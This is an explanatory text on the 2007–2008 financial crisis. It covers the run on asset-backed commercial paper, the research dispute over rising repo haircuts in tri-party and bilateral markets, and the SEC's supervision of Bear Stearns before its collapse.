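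Within a day of that announcement, the gap between the overnight rate on ABCP and the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2009) reports that ABCP outstanding fell by $190 billion in August and another $160 billion by the end of the year. Conduits that could still sell paper had to accept shorter loans. The share of new paper maturing in less than ten days rose from 66 percent to 82 percent, so more of it came due each week and investors had more frequent chances to leave.

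Conduits that couldn't sell paper turned to their sponsors. Under a liquidity guarantee, the sponsoring bank had to take the assets back at full price, regardless of their market value. In the example above, the bank would suddenly need $100 million in cash to repay investors, and the capital it needed would rise from $0.8 million to $8 million. Other sponsors faced the same demands in the same weeks. Banks hoarded cash and became reluctant to lend to each other. Conduits had also been buying the top-rated bonds from new securitizations, so without them banks found it harder to sell the mortgages they were making.

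The European Central Bank supplied about $130 billion on August 9 and another $84 billion the next day. The Federal Reserve promised to supply cash too, and later agreed to accept high-quality ABCP as collateral at the discount window. American banks that sponsored conduits could borrow there, so the Fed's lending could support the conduits indirectly. In Canada, where the guarantees were apparently narrower, some banks reportedly refused to pay when the ABCP market broke down the following week.

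### Which programs suffered runs

Covitz and colleagues studied nearly 700,000 sales of paper in 2007 by about 350 programs, their term for conduits and other issuers of ABCP. They say a program is in a run if more than 10 percent of its paper comes due in a week and it sells no new paper. The run lasts until the program sells paper again. This definition can't distinguish programs that found no lenders from those that found the interest rates too high. But the types of program that had the most runs also paid the highest rates when they sold paper, which suggests that investors were pulling back.

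Fewer than 5 percent of programs met the definition of a run in any week before August. Within weeks of the first trouble, more than 100 programs, about a third of the total, were in a run, and by the end of the year about 40 percent were. Very few recovered. Earlier in 2007, a program that had sold no paper one week usually had a 20 to 50 percent chance of selling some the next, but by December the chance was close to zero.

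Investors were more likely to abandon programs that held a single lender's mortgages, had lower ratings or could delay repayment. Outstanding paper from the single-lender mortgage programs fell from $23 billion to $2 billion between July and December, while programs that bought loans and receivables from many companies, usually with a full bank guarantee, shrank by only about 10 percent.

A program's guarantee seems to have mattered at least as much as its assets. SIVs and securities arbitrage programs each had roughly a quarter of their assets in highly rated mortgage bonds without government backing. Banks fully guaranteed the securities arbitrage programs, which were often less likely than other programs to suffer a run. SIVs had no such guarantee. In July Moody's published a report titled "SIVs: An Oasis of Calm in the Subprime Maelstrom", and by December SIVs had lost about 80 percent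 of their ABCP funding.

In August and September, programs were more likely to suffer a run than their type, sponsor, rating and repayment terms would predict. This excess risk had largely disappeared by October. It was greatest when banks were most reluctant to lend to each other, and it did not track falls in the price of subprime mortgage bonds. Covitz and colleagues suggest that investors doubted whether banks could support every program at once, and so left sound programs too.

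Covitz and colleagues call these early runs partly "indiscriminate", which may be too strong. They group programs by broad type, so some of what looks like panic could be a reaction to differences they didn't measure. The doubts about sponsors were also reasonable, since banks could hardly have funded the whole $1.2 trillion market. But those doubts gave an investor in a good conduit a reason to leave simply because others might, like the patient depositor in Diamond and Dybvig's model. In the published version, Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2013) link the runs to both program-level and wider financial risks, and find them consistent with theories of banking panics in which investors lack information about which borrowers are sound.

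### Who took the losses

Most investors got their money back. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5 percent of the ABCP outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. None of the paper with liquidity or credit guarantees defaulted, compared with 7.4 percent of extendible paper and 16.6 percent of SIV paper. Some money market funds lost money on ABCP, but McCabe reports that their sponsors covered the losses.

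The losses on the underlying assets therefore fell mainly on the sponsors. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion and investors lost $2 billion to $5 billion. These totals are rough because few banks published actual figures, so the estimates assume that conduit assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. State Street, which did publish its figures, reported an after-tax loss of $3.7 billion on $21.8 billion of assets, or about 17 percent. The split between sponsors and investors is more reliable because it is based on the record of which conduits repaid.

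Shareholders anticipated some of this. From August 8 to 10, the stock of a bank that sponsored as much ABCP as it had equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank that sponsored none. Acharya and colleagues found no such difference in any month from January to July.

The run also removed a large source of funding for lending. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, calculate that in mid-2007 ABCP financed 23 percent of private-label asset-backed securities, which are loan-backed bonds that no government agency guarantees. By mid-2009 this funding from ABCP had fallen by $662 billion, while repo against the same kind of bonds had fallen by $182 billion. The 23 percent is probably too high, because it counts all ABCP and many conduits held ordinary loans and receivables instead of bonds. Even so, ABCP funded much more of these assets than repo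 did, and its decline started earlier. Commercial banks had guaranteed most of the paper, so they suffered more from its collapse than securities dealers did.

### A gap inside supervised banks

Securities firms and money market funds lacked the protections of the 1930s because of their legal form. Most conduits, however, were backed by banks that supervisors already oversaw. The supervisors knew about the banks' guarantees and had considered raising the capital charge on them as early as 2001. Extending regulation to more firms would not have fixed the problem, because the capital rule misclassified the guarantees. It treated them as help with a temporary shortage of cash, when in practice the banks had also promised to absorb the losses on bad loans. Spain and Portugal avoided this by requiring the same capital whether a bank held the assets itself or placed them in a conduit.

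This doesn't explain the whole market. Covitz and colleagues report that programs with sponsors other than banks, such as mortgage lenders and asset managers, more than doubled between 2004 and 2007, to $400 billion. Some of those sponsors bought full guarantees from commercial banks, which brought the risk back to supervised firms. Others relied on extendible paper or on selling assets, and investors abandoned these programs most quickly. If American regulators had required banks to hold full capital against their guarantees in 2004, some of the business might have moved to these weaker programs.

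## Repo markets: how rising haircuts work as withdrawals

A repo lender can run even though it holds bonds worth more than its loan. The loan usually comes due the next day, and the lender can take money back by refusing to renew, as buyers of ABCP did in August 2007, or by demanding a larger haircut when it renews. A larger haircut can ruin a firm that has borrowed heavily. Economists still dispute how much damage rising haircuts did in 2007 and 2008, mainly because nobody collected figures for a large part of the repo market.

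### What a larger haircut does to a borrower

If F is the loan and C is the market value of the collateral, the haircut is

h = 1 − F/C

A loan of $95 against bonds worth $100 has a haircut of 5 percent. The borrower pays for that 5 percent with its own money, so the maximum value of bonds it can hold is its equity divided by the haircut.

A securities firm with $5 billion of equity and a 5 percent haircut can buy $5 billion of bonds, borrow $4.75 billion against them, buy more bonds with the cash, and repeat these steps until it has $100 billion of bonds and $95 billion of debt. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011), in *Repo Runs*, describe this process and note that the result is an upper limit, because dealers generally borrow less than their haircuts allow.

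Now suppose lenders raise the haircut to 20 percent. They will lend only $80 billion against the same bonds, so the firm must find $15 billion. The firm is as short of cash as if lenders had refused to renew $15 billion of loans, even though no lender has left.

If the firm can't raise that money elsewhere, it has to sell $75 billion of bonds to close the $15 billion gap. Each dollar of bonds sold brings in a dollar, but the firm loses the 80 cents it could have borrowed against them, so the gap shrinks by only 20 cents. The firm is left with $25 billion of bonds, the most that $5 billion of equity can support at the new haircut.

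Sales that large would push the price down. The table shows the firm's position, in billions of dollars, if the price drops before the firm has sold much.

| After the haircut rises to 20% | Value of bonds | Debt | Equity | Bonds it can keep | Bonds it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price unchanged | 100 | 95 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Price down 2% | 98 | 95 | 3 | 15 | 83 |
| Price down 4% | 96 | 95 | 1 | 5 | 91 |
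| Price down 5% | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The firm started out solvent, but its own sales could push prices down 5 percent, which would wipe out its equity even if every bond kept paying on time. Had the haircut stayed at 5 percent, heavy borrowing alone would have forced the firm to sell $38 billion of bonds after a 2 percent price drop, because its remaining equity could support only $60 billion. The higher haircut more than doubles the amount it has to sell.

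Other firms that hold the same bonds also lose equity and may have to sell. The bonds' price can now move several percent in a few days, so a thin cushion of collateral no longer looks safe to lenders, and they have reason to raise haircuts again. A lender that expects others to raise haircuts does better to raise its own first, much like a depositor in Diamond and Dybvig's model who expects others to withdraw.

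In Gorton and Metrick's example for the whole market, dealers finance $10 trillion of securities at a zero haircut. If the average haircut rises to 20 percent, they lose $2 trillion of funding. Banks raised some money by issuing new securities early in the crisis, but far less than they needed.

### The haircuts dealers charged each other

Gorton and Metrick argue that rising haircuts worked like withdrawals across the financial system. Their haircut data come from one dealer bank's trades with other dealers and cover nine classes of collateral, from corporate bonds to securities built from mortgage bonds, but not Treasury securities. The average haircut across the nine classes rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008.

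The rise looks larger because the index gives every class the same weight, however much borrowing it supported, and counts a class that dealers stopped accepting as a haircut of 100 percent. Dealers stopped accepting three of the nine classes. If all three had gone by the peak, they contributed 33 points to the index, and the average haircut on the other six was about 25 percent. Counting a rejected bond as 100 percent is fair, since nobody will lend against it. Even a 25 percent haircut would let the firm in the example keep only $20 billion of its $100 billion of bonds.

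Gorton and Metrick also examined which measures moved together during the crisis. They tracked the cost of insuring risky subprime bonds, which rose more than tenfold between January and the end of July 2007. To measure banks' fear of lending to each other, they used the gap between the rate on three-month loans among banks and the overnight rate that traders expected over the same months. This gap stayed near 0.08 percentage points until late July 2007, reached 0.40 on August 9, and peaked at 3.64 in October 2008.

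The prices of bonds unrelated to housing, such as those backed by car loans and credit card debt, moved with banks' fear of each other and not with the subprime measure. Repo interest rates did the same in all five classes of collateral that Gorton and Metrick could test. Haircuts did not follow this pattern, and in three of the five classes they rose when the collateral's price was about to become more volatile. Nothing else Gorton and Metrick tested helped explain haircuts in those three classes. This fits the idea that lenders set haircuts according to how unsure they are of what the bonds would sell for.

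Gorton and Metrick's study doesn't establish that haircuts drove the crisis. Nobody can observe how much volatility lenders expected, so they used actual volatility over the following four weeks as a stand-in. But if higher haircuts force borrowers to sell, the sales will make prices volatile, and haircuts and volatility would rise together even if lenders hadn't expected any volatility. Gorton and Metrick call their results correlations and say the exact causes can't be separated. They also had no figures for how much money dealers lent at each haircut. A 50 percent haircut on a bond that few firms financed with repo would have removed little funding.

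The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), an industry body, says Gorton and Metrick's sample is unrepresentative because it contains only complex securitized bonds. The sample also includes corporate bonds. A better objection is that it leaves out Treasury and agency securities. These securities made up about 82 percent of the collateral in tri-party repo from July 2008 to January 2010, by Copeland and colleagues' count, and lenders left their haircuts on them almost unchanged.

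ICMA also estimates that rising haircuts reduced the value of collateral in the European repo market by less than 3 percent between 2007 and 2009, while the market shrank by 28 percent from June 2007 to June 2009. But about 80 percent of European collateral was government securities, so the estimate is weak evidence about American mortgage bonds. ICMA adds that lenders often responded by cutting credit lines, shortening loans and accepting fewer kinds of collateral. Haircuts are therefore a poor measure of how much money lenders withdrew, and could understate it as easily as overstate it.

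### Tri-party and bilateral repo

The other studies in this dispute reach different conclusions partly because they examine a different kind of repo, called tri-party repo. In the American tri-party market in 2008, either JPMorgan Chase or Bank of New York Mellon acted as the clearing bank between the cash lender and the dealer. Money market funds supplied between a quarter and a third of the cash. Another quarter came from securities lenders, which lend out investors' stocks and bonds, take cash as security, and need somewhere to invest it.

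An overnight tri-party loan in 2008 worked as follows:

1. Before 10 a.m., a money market fund and a dealer usually agreed on the amount, the interest rate and the classes of securities the fund would accept.
2. At about 6 p.m., the clearing bank moved the cash to the dealer's account and the securities to the fund's account, after checking that they were worth enough to cover the haircut.
3. Between 8 and 8:30 the next morning, the clearing bank returned the cash to the fund and the securities to the dealer. This step was called the unwind, and it applied even to loans that had days left to run.
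4. The clearing bank lent the dealer money during the day. In the evening, new and continuing loans replaced the clearing bank's money.

The unwind let dealers deliver securities to buyers during the day. It also meant that a fund was exposed to the dealer only overnight and was an unsecured depositor at the clearing bank during the day. Copeland and colleagues suggest that cash lenders therefore felt they could always withdraw from a troubled dealer before it went bankrupt, and so focused less on haircuts. But every morning the clearing bank took over each dealer's whole loan, which for the largest dealers was more than $100 billion. If the bank had refused to lend to a dealer, that dealer would have lost its funding before any fund had decided to leave.

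In bilateral repo, the borrower and lender settle directly. Dealers use it to lend to each other and to clients such as hedge funds, and they can negotiate a haircut for each trade. In tri-party repo, the haircuts were listed in an appendix to a legal agreement among the lender, the dealer and the clearing bank, and changing them could take a day or two.

### What happened in tri-party repo

Krishnamurthy and colleagues wanted to know how much outside money repo had brought into shadow banking, and how much of it left. The usual figures don't measure this because they count the same money several times. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $1 from dealer A against a Treasury bond, dealer A borrows $1 from dealer B against the same bond, and dealer B borrows $1 from a money market fund against it. There are now $3 of repo loans, but only $1 came from outside. The Federal Reserve's statistics on the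 largest dealers would report $2. In late 2007, these statistics showed about four times as much repo as money market funds and securities lenders together provided.

They therefore collected about 16,000 repos from the regulatory filings of the 20 largest families of money market funds and added survey data on securities lenders. In mid-2007, these two groups financed $196 billion of private-label asset-backed securities through repo, about 4 percent of the $5.2 trillion outstanding. By early 2009, only $14 billion was left. The drop was much smaller than the one in ABCP. It also came later, because this repo kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

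Haircuts on this collateral rose only from about 3–4 percent to 5–7 percent. At 7 percent, the firm in the example could keep about $71 billion of its bonds. Most lenders did not tighten terms much before they stopped accepting the collateral.

These lenders seem to have avoided particular bonds more than particular dealers. On September 30, 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, money market funds charged dealers nearly the same haircut on a given type of collateral, regardless of how likely investors thought each dealer was to default. Dealers with Treasury and agency securities could usually still borrow. Funding losses were concentrated in firms that had relied on other collateral, so a contraction that was small for the whole system could still be serious for those firms. Just before Bear Stearns collapsed, private securities backed almost half of the repo that Merrill Lynch,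 Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup each got from money market funds.

Copeland and colleagues had daily records covering more than three-quarters of tri-party repo from July 2008 to January 2010. They measured the extra collateral as a percentage of the loan, which gives slightly larger numbers than the haircut. This percentage hardly changed for loans backed by Treasury and agency securities, but rose from about 5 percent to 7 percent for loans backed by other collateral. The amount a dealer borrowed from a given lender typically did not change from one day to the next.

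Lehman was the exception. It had 69 tri-party lenders on Monday, September 8, 41 by that Friday and 16 on the following Monday, when its parent company filed for bankruptcy. The collateral it posted fell by 12 percent on one day that week and 26 percent on another. Yet even on that Friday, lenders required only about one percentage point more collateral from Lehman than from other large dealers, and most of that difference was due to Lehman's worse securities. Part of the decline in posted collateral came from Lehman selling assets and losing clients. But lenders pulled back from every kind of collateral it had, including Treasuries, so they were avoiding the firm itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would have missed this because each fund reported its holdings only once a quarter.

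Copeland and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that there was no system-wide run on repo. The data begin in July 2008, almost a year after the crisis started, and cover only the tri-party market. In that market, the collateral that dealers posted fell from almost $2.5 trillion before Lehman's bankruptcy to a little over $1.5 trillion by the following summer. Collateral other than Treasury and agency securities fell from about $600 billion to $300 billion. Copeland and colleagues attribute the overall decline to dealers shrinking their balance sheets, falling prices, maturing bonds and the Federal Reserve's purchases of mortgage securities. The gradual pace of the decline supports this explanation, but a gradual withdrawal by lenders would look much the same in the totals.

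The Federal Reserve was also supporting the market throughout the period. Since March 2008 it had offered the largest dealers overnight loans through the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which worked like a discount window for firms that weren't banks. Dealers' use of it surged after Lehman's bankruptcy, and tri-party repo fell most sharply in early October, when dealers began to borrow less from the facility. Lenders may also have stayed in the market because they knew the facility existed. The stability of tri-party repo is therefore poor evidence of how lenders would have behaved without a lender of last resort.

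### Why haircuts jumped in one market and not the other

Copeland and colleagues compared tri-party repo with survey data on dealers' loans to hedge funds and other clients. By 2009, the haircuts dealers imposed on these clients for corporate bonds were over 10 percentage points higher than those tri-party lenders imposed on dealers. For subprime mortgage bonds, the difference at times exceeded 40 points. The survey data also address part of ICMA's criticism, because they show a large rise in haircuts in a second set of bilateral trades.

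The same bonds often passed through both markets. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $95 million from a dealer against $100 million of mortgage bonds, and the dealer borrows $95 million from a tri-party lender against the same bonds. Then the tri-party haircut rises to 7 percent and the dealer raises its client's haircut to 30 percent. The hedge fund loses $25 million of funding, while the tri-party records show a decline of only $2 million. The dealer now borrows $93 million and lends $70 million, so it gains $23 million in cash.

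A dealer that is worried about its own funding would want that cash. Krishnamurthy and colleagues think this is roughly what happened, and that it was more like a credit crunch, in which dealers tightened terms for their borrowers, than a run by depositors. The hedge fund must sell bonds either way, but the distinction matters for explaining the crisis, because in a credit crunch the dealers' trouble comes first and causes the high haircuts.

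The two groups of lenders also had different ways of protecting themselves. Dealers trade bonds for a living, so they can sell collateral if a borrower fails, and a large enough haircut makes the loan safe for them. SEC rules prevent money market funds from holding some of the securities they accept as collateral. A fund must also worry that its own investors may redeem their shares when they hear it has lent to a dealer in trouble, however good the collateral is. A higher haircut doesn't prevent those redemptions, so the fund prefers to stop lending.

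This plausibly explains the contrast between funds lending to dealers and dealers lending to clients. It works less well for Gorton and Metrick's data, in which dealers were the borrowers, as they were in tri-party repo. If those haircuts are typical, dealers demanded much larger haircuts from each other than money market funds demanded from them. Dealers may have understood each other's weaknesses better than the funds did, or they may have been short of cash themselves. The available data can't distinguish between these explanations.

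### The lenders missing from the records

Even the size of bilateral repo is uncertain. ICMA says tri-party may have accounted for almost two-thirds of American repo. Copeland and colleagues estimate that it made up about 40 percent of dealers' repo borrowing in the summer of 2008. A 2004 industry survey implies about a quarter, and Gorton and Metrick cite an estimate of 10 to 15 percent. Depending on which figure is right, a study of tri-party repo could cover most of the market or only a small part of it.

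In *Who Ran on Repo?*, Gorton, Metrick and Ross (2020) use the Federal Reserve's accounts of who lends to whom in the economy to measure repo funding. The data on borrowing are fairly complete because banks and dealers report what they borrow, but many lenders report nothing. Net repo funding of American banks and dealers from all lenders, reporting or not, fell by $914 billion between mid-2007 and early 2009, to less than half its earlier level. This figure includes some unsecured overnight loans to banks, which the accounts did not separate from repo at the time.

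| Net repo lending | Mid-2007 | Early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders the accounts can't identify | $632 billion | $63 billion |
| Foreign lenders that reported | $519 billion | $53 billion |
| Money market funds | $435 billion | $578 billion |

Money market funds lent more through repo at the end of the crisis than at the beginning, partly because investors leaving other short-term investments moved their cash into the funds. The funds' total repo lending alone therefore shows no run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a contraction because they also looked at collateral and securities lenders, but their data could not include lenders that did not report to anyone.

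The identity of these lenders is partly a guess. The unidentified amount is the difference between reported borrowing and reported lending, so it also includes any errors in either. Gorton and colleagues point to the 2004 survey, in which hedge funds and other investment managers accounted for about 17 percent of dealers' bilateral repo and money market funds for only about 2 percent. But the survey didn't separate borrowing from lending. Only hedge funds that lent their own cash could have withdrawn it from the system. Those that borrowed from dealers would have been links in the chain, as in the example where $1 becomes $3 of repo.

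The accounts also don't record what collateral the missing lenders accepted. If it was mostly Treasuries, the drop in their lending does little to explain why dealers could no longer finance mortgage bonds. Lending could also have dropped because dealers cut their holdings and needed less money, although lending by the identified money market funds kept growing while the rest fell steeply.

### Collateral that firms took to the Federal Reserve

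Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018) replied directly to the tri-party studies in *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, looking for signs of withdrawals in the Federal Reserve's emergency lending records. A firm facing a higher haircut could sell the bond or borrow against it at the Federal Reserve. If higher haircuts reduced firms' funding, the types of collateral whose haircuts rose most should have appeared in those records.

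They tested this with three lending programs: the overnight loans to dealers; the Term Auction Facility, which lent cash to banks; and the Term Securities Lending Facility, which lent dealers Treasury securities in exchange for riskier ones. For each firm and type of collateral, they compared the change in the amount pledged with the change in the haircut that Gorton and Metrick had recorded. They allowed for falls in the firm's share price, the cost of insuring its debt, and general fear among banks.

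The study found no reliable connection between haircuts and borrowing from the Federal Reserve's programs before Lehman failed, but it found a strong one afterwards for the securities lending program. A 10-point rise in the haircut on a type of collateral was associated with extra borrowing against it within the week, equal to about 0.23 percent of a firm's 2007 assets. For Goldman Sachs, with assets of $1.12 trillion, that would be about $2.5 billion. The connection was weaker for the auctions of cash to banks, and the estimate for overnight loans to dealers was too imprecise to count as evidence of a connection.

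This is the best evidence that bilateral haircuts affected how firms financed real quantities of bonds, but it has gaps. In mid-September 2008, just as Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve began accepting a wider range of securities from dealers. Haircuts were rising at the same time, so dealers may have brought some types of securities because they were newly eligible rather than because their haircuts had risen. Haircuts and the other factors together explain only about 3 percent of the variation in firms' use of the securities lending program.

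Firms may also have turned to the Federal Reserve because borrowing there was cheap. It hardly changed its haircuts during the crisis, so its terms looked better as private ones got worse. Krishnamurthy and colleagues calculate that at the start of October 2008 a dealer paid 1.51 percent to swap risky securities for Treasuries, while private repo rates on the two differed by about 7 percentage points. Even a dealer that could still have borrowed privately had good reason to use the program, so the collateral the program took in does not measure how much private lending had disappeared.

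### What is settled, and what would settle the rest

Haircuts on risky securities rose sharply in at least two parts of the bilateral market. In tri-party repo they rose little, and most money market funds that no longer wanted such securities stopped lending against them. Lenders withdrew funding from Lehman within days. Repo from money market funds and securities lenders provided much less funding for private asset-backed securities than asset-backed commercial paper did. None of the studies seriously disputes these findings, and together they rule out the simplest account, that rising haircuts drained depositors' cash from the whole repo market.

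Haircuts may have done most of their damage in bilateral repo, where firms with little equity had to sell bonds, which lowered prices for everyone. Evidence from the Federal Reserve's programs makes this more likely for the months after Lehman failed. For the first year of the crisis, Gorton and Metrick's case still depends mainly on data about haircuts, without data on the amount of repo they applied to.

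Which protection would help depends on whether lenders raise haircuts or stop lending. Copeland and colleagues consider a rule that sets a minimum haircut of 15 percent on an asset whose haircut would otherwise go from 5 percent in good times to 25 percent in bad ones. The haircut would then rise 10 points in a crisis instead of 20. That could slow forced sales in bilateral repo, but it would do little about tri-party lenders who leave without raising haircuts. Longer loans or a lender of last resort would be more useful in that case.

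To settle the dispute, researchers would need daily records of bilateral repo from 2007 and 2008 that give the lender, borrower, collateral, haircut and amount of each loan. They would also need to trace bonds from one loan to the next, to avoid counting the same cash twice, and to see whether borrowers who faced higher haircuts then sold assets. Krishnamurthy and colleagues knew of no such data, public or held by regulators, and Gorton and colleagues say that in many cases nobody ever collected the raw figures. Least is known about the lenders that had no duty to report, and tri-party records are better largely because regulated institutions dominate that market.

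## Investment banks: voluntary supervision and the loss of funding

In March 2008 lenders stopped renewing repo loans to Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five big American investment banks, and within a week it was preparing to file for bankruptcy. It had met the capital and liquidity tests set by its supervisor, the SEC, which had modeled them on bank supervision. But unlike commercial banks, Bear Stearns had no right to borrow from the Federal Reserve when private lenders left.

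### How cash leaves an investment bank

An investment bank funds itself in markets instead of with insured deposits. In February 2008 Bear Stearns owned $141 billion of securities and similar assets and had pledged 55 percent of them as collateral. *The Failure Mechanics of Dealer Banks* (Duffie, 2009) uses an invented firm, Alpha Bank, to explain how such a bank fails. After heavy trading losses, four groups can drain Alpha Bank's cash.

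Repo lenders could withdraw the fastest, because about 70 percent of dealers' borrowing against the main kinds of bonds was overnight. Even a lender with good collateral has reasons to leave. If the firm fails, the lender has to sell the bonds, may get less than it is owed, and may face a lawsuit over how it sold them. It can avoid this by lending to another firm the next day.

A large investment bank usually acts as a prime broker for hedge funds, which means it holds their cash and securities, executes their trades and lends to them. It loses funding when the funds move their accounts. Suppose one fund has left $150 million in cash with its broker, and the broker has lent $100 million of it to another fund. If the first fund leaves, the broker must find that $100 million elsewhere. Brokers also borrow against their clients' securities, and they lose this collateral when the clients leave.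 Under American rules, a broker that lends a client $100 can pledge $140 of the client's securities for its own borrowing. In London, brokers could mix clients' cash with their own, so Duffie compares that cash to an uninsured deposit.

Companies and funds that have derivatives contracts with the firm can also withdraw. Derivatives are contracts that transfer financial risk, such as insurance against a borrower's default. A hedge fund that fears the firm will fail can ask another dealer to take over the firm's side of the contract (a novation), and the firm may then have to return cash it held as collateral. Others propose new trades that pay them cash up front. The firm could avoid these trades by quoting bad prices, but that would reveal its weakness, so at first it keeps paying.

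The last group has only one member, the clearing bank, which normally lends to the firm during the day while payments come in. If it refuses, the firm can't pay what it owes that day, even if it owns plenty of securities. In Duffie's story, the clearing bank's refusal finally bankrupts Alpha.

The four groups have the same reason to hurry as the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but the amount they can withdraw is harder to work out in advance. A bank can add up its deposits, while an investment bank would have to guess how many clients will leave, what new trades its counterparties will want, and how much its clearing bank will tolerate. A weak firm may also spend cash to look strong. In June 2007 Bear Stearns offered to lend $3.2 billion to one of its own failing hedge funds, which Duffie interprets as partly an attempt to protect its reputation. The fund still collapsed the next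 month.

### The program of 2004

The SEC had long regulated broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities and hold customers' accounts. But an investment bank's holding company also owned many other businesses, and no American agency had authority over the whole group. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let commercial and investment banks combine again, left this gap open.

The European Union was about to restrict the operations of foreign financial groups that had no supervisor for the whole group at home, which gave the investment banks a reason to want one. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise them through its Consolidated Supervised Entity program. A firm that joined let the SEC examine its holding company and unregulated affiliates. In return, its broker-dealer could use its own mathematical models to calculate the capital it needed, which the firms expected to be more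 favorable than the standard rule. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

The main account of how the program worked is *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit by the SEC Office of Inspector General that a senior senator requested after Bear Stearns collapsed. The table compares the program's tests with Bear Stearns' position, using the firm's own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate.

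| Measure | What the SEC asked for | Bear Stearns |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the whole group | At least 10 percent of assets, weighted by risk | Above 10 percent throughout |
| Cash and easily sold securities | $5 billion, or $10 billion for each of the larger firms | $21 billion in early March 2008 |
| Total assets compared with equity | No limit | About 33 to 1 |

About 13 SEC staff monitored the five firms, which had combined balance sheets of about $4 trillion. They worked in teams of three, mostly through meetings and informal discussions, and another seven staff carried out inspections. The SEC admitted four of the firms, including Bear Stearns, to the program before it had finished inspecting them. In 2007 its chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspecting the holding companies to another part of the agency, and the new inspectors had not completed any inspections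 when the auditors checked.

A firm could also leave at any time. Cox later argued, in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), that this had weakened the program from the start. But a firm that left would have lost its favorable capital treatment and faced the European restrictions again, so the SEC had more leverage over the firms than the word "voluntary" suggests.

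### What the liquidity test left out

The SEC wanted each firm to be able to survive for a year without new unsecured borrowing. It also told the firms not to count on cash held in regulated subsidiaries, because regulators might stop the firms from moving it in a crisis. These assumptions were demanding, but SEC staff assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral, though perhaps on worse terms.

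Suppose a firm has $100 billion of bonds and a $10 billion cash reserve. It has borrowed $80 billion through overnight repo and $10 billion in unsecured loans due within the year, and the rest of its funding is long-term debt and equity. It passes the test because its reserve covers every unsecured loan coming due. But if repo lenders decline to renew one-eighth of their loans, repaying them uses up the reserve the next morning. The firm gets back bonds worth $10 billion plus the haircut, but now has to sell them or find another lender.

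A firm could also make the test easier to pass by making itself more fragile. If the same firm replaced $5 billion of its unsecured loans with overnight repo, it would need only $5 billion in reserve to pass, even though lenders could withdraw $85 billion overnight instead of $80 billion. Bear Stearns made this kind of shift from late 2006, relying increasingly on secured borrowing, which was cheaper and, according to SEC staff, widely believed to be more reliable.

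Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, pointed out that whether the assumption about secured borrowing is reasonable depends on the central bank. A firm that can always borrow from the central bank against its collateral doesn't need to plan for private lenders refusing to lend. Commercial banks were close to that position because they had the discount window. The SEC knew that investment banks were not, and it said it had designed the program for firms without "an external liquidity provider", but it still assumed in its test that somebody would lend to them.

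Bear Stearns' own planners were more cautious. In November 2006 they began to arrange secured loans that lenders had committed to in advance, and they developed a 60-day cash forecast that did not assume all secured funding would remain available. Some of these loans required the lender to give months of notice before demanding repayment. The firm's cash reserve rose from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008.

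### Bear Stearns' last week

Rumors that Bear Stearns was short of cash spread in the week of Monday, March 10. The firm's reserve fell from $18 billion on Monday to $2 billion on Thursday, according to Trivedi's (2008) summary of a letter from Cox to the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors.

By Tuesday afternoon, Goldman Sachs, Credit Suisse and Deutsche Bank were getting a flood of requests to take over other firms' derivatives contracts with Bear Stearns. According to press accounts that Duffie collected, Credit Suisse told its traders that its credit-risk managers had to approve each one. Goldman Sachs turned down a request from a hedge fund that day and offered to accept it the next morning. A refusal like this could have alarmed Bear Stearns' other trading partners even if Goldman Sachs only wanted time to consider the request. Also on Tuesday, Cox said he was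 comfortable with the amount of capital at the big investment banks, according to the Washington Examiner.

During the week, some repo lenders told Bear Stearns they would not renew their loans, while others demanded larger haircuts or disputed the value of its collateral. Hedge funds moved their cash to other brokers. Cox told the Senate in April that lenders had refused to lend even against federal agency bonds worth more than the loan.

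On Friday, March 14, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to Bear Stearns through JPMorgan Chase, a commercial bank that, unlike Bear Stearns, could borrow from the Fed. After the markets closed that day, it became clear that the loan would not stop the run. Bear Stearns concluded that it would have to file for bankruptcy on Monday unless somebody bought it. On Sunday, JPMorgan agreed to buy it with financing from the New York Fed.

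Bear Stearns lost $16 billion of its reserve in about three days. At that pace, the $5 billion the SEC required would have lasted about a day.

### The audit and the SEC's reply

The SEC Office of Inspector General's September 2008 audit found that SEC staff had seen many warning signs at Bear Stearns and done little about them, though the auditors did not try to prove that poor supervision caused the collapse. Staff knew that the firm's mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded its own limits, and that its risk managers were understaffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. The auditors found no record that staff had discussed with the firm what would happen if nobody would buy mortgage bonds while the underlying loans were also going bad. Kyle found no sign that staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008, and the firm raised none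 in 2007 or 2008.

Cox welcomed all 26 of the audit's recommendations and blamed the lack of legal authority. "Voluntary regulation does not work," he said. But the SEC division that ran the program called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and complained that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior managers or anyone in Bear Stearns' management about key points. Kyle had spent only three hours with the division's staff and had relied heavily on informal notes.

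The division also argued that the audit had misunderstood Bear Stearns's collapse. It said the firm had enough capital and failed because lenders refused to lend even against good collateral, which no regulator in the world had planned for. It compared the SEC's rules to a levee that was built ten feet high, when international standards required eight, and was hit by a fifteen-foot storm surge. It added that insured banks had also failed since then.

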